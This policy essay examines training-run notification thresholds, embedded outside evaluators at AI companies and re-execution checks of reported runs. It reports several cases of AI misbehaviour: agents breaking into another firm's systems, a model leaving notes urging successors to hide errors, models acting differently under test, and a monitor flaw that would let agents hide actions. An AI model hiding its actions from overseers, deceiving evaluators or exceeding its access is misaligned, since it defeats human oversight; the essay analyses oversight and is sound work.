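N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Chips run below peak speed mainly because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. The cluster performs

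100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which several American rules use as a threshold, it needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days.

By the first formula, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would train a dense model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens.

The developer knows all of these numbers. An outsider might learn the number of chips and the run's start and end dates, but is unlikely to know the utilisation. The run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. Its length also depends on numerical precision. The figure of 989 teraFLOP is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip's peak speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training could reach the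 threshold in about half the time.

The Commission accepts either method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that turns out to need 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, and give no notice at the start. For this reason, the Commission also expects developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to track their compute closely during training and to give notice if they find that they will cross it.

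### The triggers that governments have written

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, came closest to requiring regular advance notice. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general models that could pose serious security risks. Until the department set other conditions, the threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. The reports would cover current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power, which officials could have compared with the planned runs.

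The department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have made these reports quarterly. Each would have covered the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months, and officials would have kept it confidential. A company that no longer met the conditions would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. A company that planned a run just after filing could have finished a 29-day computation before its next report was due, even though each report covered six months of plans. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (U.S. Code, note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

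The main notification duty now in force is the EU's. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks, after a general-purpose model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that the threshold will be met. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate this compute before the large pretraining run starts, so the notice can come before training.

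The Act sets no minimum period between the notice and the start of training, so the notice may not come in advance. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A developer that made its estimate, started training at once and used the full two weeks to notify would announce a run that had already finished. However, a developer will usually know its plans much earlier than that, and such a delay would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to notify "without delay".

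The EU notice also contains little information. The guidelines call for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method of estimation, which covers only one of Belfield's eight items. A developer can add evidence about its model's expected abilities to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is doubtful whether a developer would have to give notice of a model intended only for in-house use.

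The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later.

*California SB 53* (2025) also uses a compute threshold, but to decide which companies it covers. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and "intends to use" that many. It must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model to others, which may be months after training ends. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials might learn from these summaries about a model that the public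 has not heard of, but not about a run that is about to begin.

The phrase "intends to use" again requires judging intentions. The EU guidelines are better on this point because they refer to planning and the allocation of chips, which leave records that an inspector could ask to see.

New York's law is similar, because the state rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not individual training runs, and the company renews it every two years unless something changes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the new state office can consider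 "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the office might be able to add a notice of training runs later. Cooley also reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

| | Compute trigger | Later training stages | Advance notice of a run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; lower for biological data | No explicit rule for adding them up | Yes; the proposed rule covered plans for the next six months | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
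| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Count, with most other compute that improves the model | Often, but with no minimum period | In force since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count | No; a report is due by release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | No; a statement about the company | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

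California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, and whether anyone outside the company can verify this.

### What counts as one run

A developer can stay below the compute threshold for giving notice by counting one large training run as several smaller ones, unless the rules specify which computations belong to the same run. NATO accused Russia of doing this with its military exercises.

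Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then improves it through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 1.5 × 10²⁵. No single computation reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, so a trigger that considers each one separately would never require a notice. The EU, California and New York all count the later rounds together with the original training. On that basis the total passes 10²⁶ in the third round. (It passed the EU's lower threshold during pretraining.)

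Cumulative counting creates a different problem, because the total stays above the threshold permanently. The EU guidelines treat all later development by the same developer as part of the same model, and the duty to notify arises when the model reaches the threshold. A later round of reinforcement learning might therefore make the model much more dangerous without requiring a new notice. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could give another notice each time the total grows by a quarter from its level at the last notice.

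It should also count the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute. The Commission says that if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning would cover failed attempts in reinforcement learning. The state laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning but do not specify whether this includes the attempts.

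A developer can also make several specialised models from one base. If the base took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of five versions took another 10²⁵, each version would total 9 × 10²⁵, although the developer would have used 1.3 × 10²⁶ on the whole family. Adding up all the training on a common base would capture the larger figure. The EU already requires such a sum if the developer merges the weights of several versions into one model.

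The EU applies a different rule when another company does the later training. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, that company takes on a model provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the most advanced class of models. A company that modifies someone else's powerful open-weight model can therefore do a lot of training without notifying anyone.

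Distillation is harder for a FLOP trigger to catch. A developer trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), so the student gains some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. Suppose a student with 100 billion weights trains on 10 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a teacher with a trillion weights generated one trillion of those tokens. At two operations per weight per token, generating them took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate the tokens but exclude the compute that trained the teacher, so the total is 8 × 10²⁴, below every threshold in the table. If the teacher had generated all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

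Lawyers read the EU guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that the compute used to train a larger model also counts toward a smaller variant derived from it. The guidelines' annex on counting compute suggests otherwise, since it lists the training of a teacher model among the compute that developers need not include. The law firm's reading makes more sense if the same developer made both models, because the guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

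The first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state dropped this test in the 2026 amendments. A voluntary scheme could revive it by requiring notice when the teacher model was above the compute threshold and the student model cost more than a set amount. The rule would work best when a company distils its own model, because a company distilling a rival's model through a paid service may not know how much compute the rival used.

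A developer might run 100 experiments of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, a total of 5 × 10²⁶, before it trains the model it plans to sell. The EU guidelines add up this compute if each experiment continues from the weights of the previous one, but exclude it if the experiments start afresh and people only learn from the results. In the second case, the experiments would not trigger the state laws either, because those laws count compute for each model.

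Whether this is a gap depends on the purpose of the notice. If the aim is to warn people that a powerful model is coming, the exclusion is reasonable, since none of the experiments produces one. If the aim is to show how fast a developer is advancing, the exclusion leaves out work that may let the developer's next run achieve more with the same compute. A threshold on a developer's total training compute over any 90 days would catch the experiments, whatever the developer called them. It would also catch much routine work and require the developer to report regularly how it divides its compute among uses.

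Developers can also split one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the cluster in the example above. A rule based on the total compute used to train a model would still cover the run, but a requirement to report large clusters might miss every site. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to split runs this way mainly if governments prohibit large ones. A developer that only has to announce a run has less reason to accept the inconvenience of splitting it.

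None of these triggers covers capabilities that a developer gains by using more compute for inference. Without any change to its weights, a finished model may solve harder problems if it can reason for longer, make many attempts or run as several copies working together. For a dense model with a trillion weights, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to generate about 50 trillion tokens. The EU counts this compute if the developer uses the output as private training data, but not if the model is simply working on a problem. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but acknowledge that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference too.

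Counting inference compute toward the training total would not help much, since a popular model would pass any threshold by answering customers. A separate notice threshold for the compute a developer uses on a single internal project would be more useful. The developer could also promise to report when a model with extra inference compute passes a named test, although that notice would come after the model had gained the ability being tested.

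### What a notice proves

Suppose a developer tells a government office on 1 February that it will start training on 1 March and expects to finish on 30 March, using 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips at a named site. The notice proves only that the developer made these claims on 1 February. Confirming that the run took place as described would require evidence from the computation itself, and ruling out another run elsewhere would require an account of all the developer's chips. The notice also cannot show that the model is safe or why the developer wants it.

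A developer that gives advance notice has to describe the run before it knows what the model will be like or what evidence will come out, so it can't tailor that description to fit the result. If outsiders later learn that training lasted until the end of June, the office can calculate that the chips had time for about four times the stated compute. Many of the chips may have broken down, or the developer may have enlarged the run or also used the chips for something else. Under a duty to update, the developer should already have filed a correction in any of these cases, and if it hasn't, it has broken its promise.

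A missing notice is harder to check against events, because a developer that plans no large run sends no notice either. The proposed American rule would have reduced this ambiguity for companies already in the system by requiring them to confirm each quarter that nothing had changed. A voluntary scheme could likewise require every member to describe each quarter any runs it plans above the threshold, or to state that it plans none. To hide a run, a developer would then have to make a specific false statement, which a whistleblower could contradict and which might carry a penalty.

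Some claims in a notice are much easier to verify than a FLOP total. For example, if the developer promised two outside testers six weeks with the finished model, the testers will know whether they got the full six weeks.

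## Outside observers inside AI companies

Testers who get their promised six weeks with a model may still learn little if the developer shows them only a small part of its work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. What these evaluators can establish depends mostly on the kinds of access they get.

### Degrees of access

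Anyone with an account can query a released model to test some claims about its behaviour. If a developer says that its model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, one successful request refutes the claim, though even a thousand refusals do not prove it. Queries reveal less about what the model can do, because the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and may also block them with separate software. To measure what the model can do without these restrictions, a tester needs a version with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

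Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary. An assessor who reads the raw text can test some claims about why a model did something. For example, a model that fails a test of dangerous chemistry may lack the knowledge, or it may have reasoned that a low score would help it avoid restrictions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI. The raw reasoning can reveal either behaviour if the model writes down what actually drives its answer.

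Checkpoints add a history. An assessor who runs the same test on copies from different weeks of training can find out roughly when a behaviour appeared and which stage of training came just before it. Checkpoints also let outsiders test a model before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces this practice to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5 the company arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. (Whether the checkpoint under test is the model that people later use is a separate problem.)

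Querying a model cannot settle claims about how its developer made it or what it has done on the developer's own systems. To check the claim "we did not reward the model for hiding its mistakes", an assessor needs the training tasks, the model's attempts at them and the scores. The assessor also needs logs of the model's internal use to check what it did there.

What an assessor can conclude from the logs depends on who picks them. Suppose an assessor draws 3,000 transcripts at random from a complete archive and finds no attempt to evade monitoring. If one transcript in 1,000 contained such an attempt, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, assuming they would recognise an attempt when they saw one. In an archive of 10 million transcripts, there could still be thousands of attempts. If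 the developer chose the 3,000 transcripts, the assessor could not draw the same conclusion about the rate, because the developer could have left out transcripts that contained attempts.

Conversations with staff and access to their internal messages can help an assessor establish how the company acted, such as whether managers read a risk assessment before approving a release or whether an engineer objected. An assessor also learns from them what else to ask for, such as information about a model that nobody has mentioned. Staff can be mistaken or loyal to their employer, so an assessor would want documents to check their accounts against.

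An assessor with excellent access to a model but no access to records or staff could show that the model is dangerous. The assessor could not tell, however, whether the company had assessed the model's risks during training, as the Seoul signatories promised to do.

### The pledges of September 2026

Employee-like access, taken literally, would include everything on this list. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. Altman was under some pressure after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The details had alarmed people well outside the field.

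OpenAI had already let in three outsiders by then, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. That was too little time to review all the material themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

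From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The two researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

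The discovery of a flaw in OpenAI's private monitoring software is good evidence that internal access is worth having, since someone querying the released model could hardly have found it.

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists these resources as checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. OpenAI presents the programme as part of how it will meet the White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor or evaluator.

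Apollo has the largest team. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is 24 months of labour, compared with about six weeks in the exercise by METR and Redwood. They will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's methods for aligning or controlling it or its successors. OpenAI has already seen something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

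Apollo will assess four claims:

1. training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
2. strong tests do not provoke it;
3. models have not attempted it during internal use;
4. the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo needs different evidence for each claim. For the first, it needs the training data and the rewards. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, along with the available reasoning and scores. Apollo can test the second claim by querying models and intermediate checkpoints. Checking the fourth depends on the raw reasoning and the monitors that read it.

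The third claim is harder to verify because it covers everything that models have done inside the company. OpenAI says the first stage of the work includes access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour they flagged. Flagged behaviour does not include what the monitors missed, so verifying the claim convincingly would require a sample of ordinary internal use, preferably one that Apollo draws itself.

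METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read the model's attempts at tasks and see the monitoring records. METR decides what to investigate within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources, and can change direction as it learns more. OpenAI also intends to have METR test the company's monitoring again. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

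Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December studying OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (in which a model scores well without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in more detail than is usual. Transluce's staff will use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

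Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and will use its tools to monitor training runs and find faults in them. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will get less from it than from the other three.

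### What the assessors may hear and publish

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people who will see its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out someone who asks awkward questions. It would help if assessors could publish how many people OpenAI had rejected and, in general terms, why.

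OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a complaint about their manager therefore can't raise it confidentially with the assessors.

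Another rule limits what Apollo may publish from its conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two days in October, Apollo can report this only after establishing it independently, perhaps from logs, or obtaining a formal attestation from OpenAI that the information is correct. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

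This procedure is defensible because an engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and an attestation commits the company to a specific statement that later evidence could contradict. But it also lets OpenAI veto testimony that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere, and the company learns from the request for an attestation what somebody has been saying. If only three people knew about the monitor, the engineer might prefer to keep quiet.

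OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential material from their reports. In Apollo's case, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

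Because of that last restriction, the public will learn from Transluce's report only about released models, although Transluce will also see at least one that OpenAI keeps in-house. The White House commitments of 2023 left out in-house models, and an embedded assessor is one of the few outsiders who could fill that gap. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to that committee if it cannot settle a dispute with the company's staff and executives.

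### The dispute over what OpenAI promised

OpenAI's critics compare the access it gives outside assessors with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that this access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees help assessors find their blind spots.

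Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as an employee and are not there "to do a specific job". He thought Altman's phrase was an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company have the final say over much of what assessors can investigate, or set different terms for each assessor.

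OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter to the safety claims under review.

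Ahmad's argument has some force. A team that spends four months on four precise claims may well produce firmer answers than one that looks around the company without a set task. But somebody has to know beforehand which claims matter. An auditor with a specific job would probably miss a problem that nobody had thought to list, which Korbak's auditor with a general pass could find. Such problems are presumably a large part of the risk for a company whose agents had recently surprised it by attacking another firm.

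The reply about standards is only partly right. Two months earlier, on 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed a public letter on the subject, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) gives five conditions. OpenAI was not obliged to accept the letter, but outsiders can use it as a standard for assessing the pilots. The Forum also has a written standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

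| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's pilots, on the published terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control and no ownership ties or other significant business with the developer | Transluce has editorial control, apart from redactions, and takes no payment; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several organisations take part, with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
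| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms; redaction is time-limited and protects only a few critical interests; evaluators can go straight to the board | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits; redaction can cover confidential information in general; Transluce can go to a board committee |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's list of its terms includes no such protection |
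| Access equals that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-to-one conversations | Selected models, records and staff |

OpenAI clearly meets the second condition and fails the fifth. It partly meets the third, but falls further short than it may seem. The letter would allow redaction to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, whereas OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

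Several people who signed the letter in a personal capacity had a stake in the outcome, because evaluators want more access. They included Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance, and a member of METR's policy staff. But Transluce then accepted terms well below those its leaders had called the minimum, which suggests that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the developer can invite someone else.

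Mowshowitz says people should be pleased the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them with credible partners, but should recognise that they do not fulfil Altman's September promise. Outsiders can check that promise because it was about an action. Employees can usually message a colleague without getting approval first, but these assessors cannot. OpenAI may still keep the promise later, since it could do so in stages, and it has agreed with Transluce on plans for a broader assessment in early 2027.

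### How much assurance the pilots give

Researchers proposed a more general framework in January 2026. In their definition of frontier AI auditing, a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

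The pilots belong near the bottom of this scale. Transluce has six weeks, Apollo has four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. All three see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. Even a skilled assessor who cannot choose whom to interview or freely search the company's records has little protection against a developer that wants to hide something. To move the pilots up the scale, OpenAI would have to let assessors draw their own samples, return unannounced, and compare its records with evidence it does not control.

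The scale has little bearing on Goodfire's work, because an audit is meant to inform someone other than the company. Most of the other work also concerns how OpenAI's models behave. The Accord calls for an audit of a company's controls, and METR's planned test of the monitoring system comes closest to that.

### What other developers have done

Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic are to have access like an employee's, which comes closer to meeting the letter's fifth condition than OpenAI's pilots do. Anthropic does worse than OpenAI on independence, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products, and under the letter an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

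An outside tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic for a METR report on what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also collaborated closely on that report. METR lists a 22 September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 as another partnership with Anthropic.

The heads of some other companies have publicly supported the idea. In its letter, the Forum welcomes calls for embedded evaluation and links to posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, as well as Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. xAI has given METR access to its models for risk assessments. Such cooperation is useful, but a company that takes part in one study has not promised to admit the evaluators again, and a social media post contains no terms that anyone could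 check.

### Who pays, and who reads the draft

A developer can influence an assessor that it pays. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and lends Transluce devices and office space.

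An evaluator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to do the work. METR lists its past assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's open-weight models as having no company involvement. An evaluator can study an open-weight model even if its developer disliked the last report, but it needs an invitation to work inside OpenAI. Transluce will be writing up its first pilot while OpenAI considers how much access to grant in the second.

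Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard cannot handle this kind of pressure. He also finds gaps in its conflict-of-interest rules. The employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if it is partly owned by a competitor of the company it evaluates, but the standard does not expressly bar that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

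To show how these gaps combine, Bak-Coleman invents a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group funded by the charity of the company's first investor. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. The example tests the wording well, but it is not evidence that any evaluator has behaved this way. Bak-Coleman's charge that these evaluations are already captured would need evidence from actual reports, for example that evaluators with closer ties to a company publish milder findings.

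Goodfire also has a possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer of that size could tempt an assessor to judge OpenAI leniently. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of its independence, although OpenAI could make another offer.

Cooling-off periods, which require a person to wait for a set time between working for one party and working for another, are one answer to conflicts over jobs. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Developers have a reason to want assessors to wait before joining a rival, since Reuters reported in October that they feared evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Readers of the assessors' reports would benefit more from a wait before former employees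 may assess their old company, which protects the public from overly favorable reports.

The developer can also influence an assessment by reviewing the draft. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators may have been satisfied with the result, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a password or a major finding. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

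OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is one of seven principles it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But if an assessor concludes that a company skipped a risk assessment it had promised, publishing that does not help attackers, and a delay mainly helps the company prepare its response. A fixed maximum delay would limit the harm in either case.

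### Publishing the limits of access

The most valuable term that Apollo and Transluce obtained may be permission to describe the restrictions on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and will report which questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings.

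The reason this matters is that a report of "no problem found" is only as good as the assessor's chance of finding a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a model has been evading its developer's monitors. An assessor with wide access would discover this nine times in ten, and one with narrow access three times in ten. Neither ever raises a false alarm. After a clean report from the first assessor, the reader should lower the chance to about 2%:

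(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024.

After a clean report from the second, it falls only to about 15%:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.149.

Even if the two reports used exactly the same words, a reader who knew what each assessor was allowed to see could tell them apart, at least roughly, without seeing any of the company's code or data. A list of refused requests helps in the same way. A statement such as "We asked for the logs of internal use in October, and OpenAI declined" reveals no trade secrets and stops readers from assuming that somebody checked those logs.

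The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but disclosed that it had not been able to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed the results applied to the product that customers received.

Published limits also affect the developer's behaviour. OpenAI can still decline a request from Transluce, but it must expect the public to read about the refusal. Apollo's pilot has barely started, and its disclosed terms are already under public scrutiny. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale have used those terms to argue that the pilot may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

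However, an assessor cannot request the records of a project it has never heard of, so it has no refusal to report. This makes the lack of free conversation with staff and of access to internal messages more serious than it may seem. For example, METR will study what OpenAI describes as its largest reinforcement learning run. Even if METR examines that run in depth and publishes every restriction it meets, it will still have to take OpenAI's word that no larger run exists.

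## Checking that a reported training run is described truthfully

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished its run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which took 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips. It has published the FLOP figure and says the training data contained no biological sequences. A checker wants to know whether this description is true, but the developer will not hand over the model's weights. An evaluator inside the company could read the logs, but the developer wrote them and could have falsified them.

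Training is a computation, so anyone with the same starting weights, code and data can repeat part of it. Re-execution means rerunning a sample of a declared computation to check whether it gives the reported result. It can test only what the developer declared, so finding undeclared runs requires other methods.

### Committing to a record

The developer first has to commit to its account of the run, so that it can't change the account after learning what the checker will examine. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint on 10 March, outsiders learn nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later pass off a different checkpoint as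 that one.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system for small training jobs that records hashes of the dataset, the model and the results. Anyone who later has one of these files can upload it to check whether it is the file on record. A match proves only that the files are the same, so an invented checkpoint would also match if the developer had published its hash.

For re-execution, the developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of weight updates. It saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each segment, along with the code, the training data in the order it was used, and the state of the optimiser (the part of the training software that calculates how much to change each weight). To avoid publishing thousands of checkpoint hashes, the developer can combine them in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains, called a Merkle root. If it puts the root on a public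 record, it can later prove that any particular checkpoint was in the original set.

### Re-running a sample

The check then has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash that covers the whole run.
2. The checker picks segments at random, using a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery drawn the next day.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments into a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster checks them against the published hash.
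4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment.
5. The cluster compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones and tells the checker whether the difference is within an agreed tolerance.

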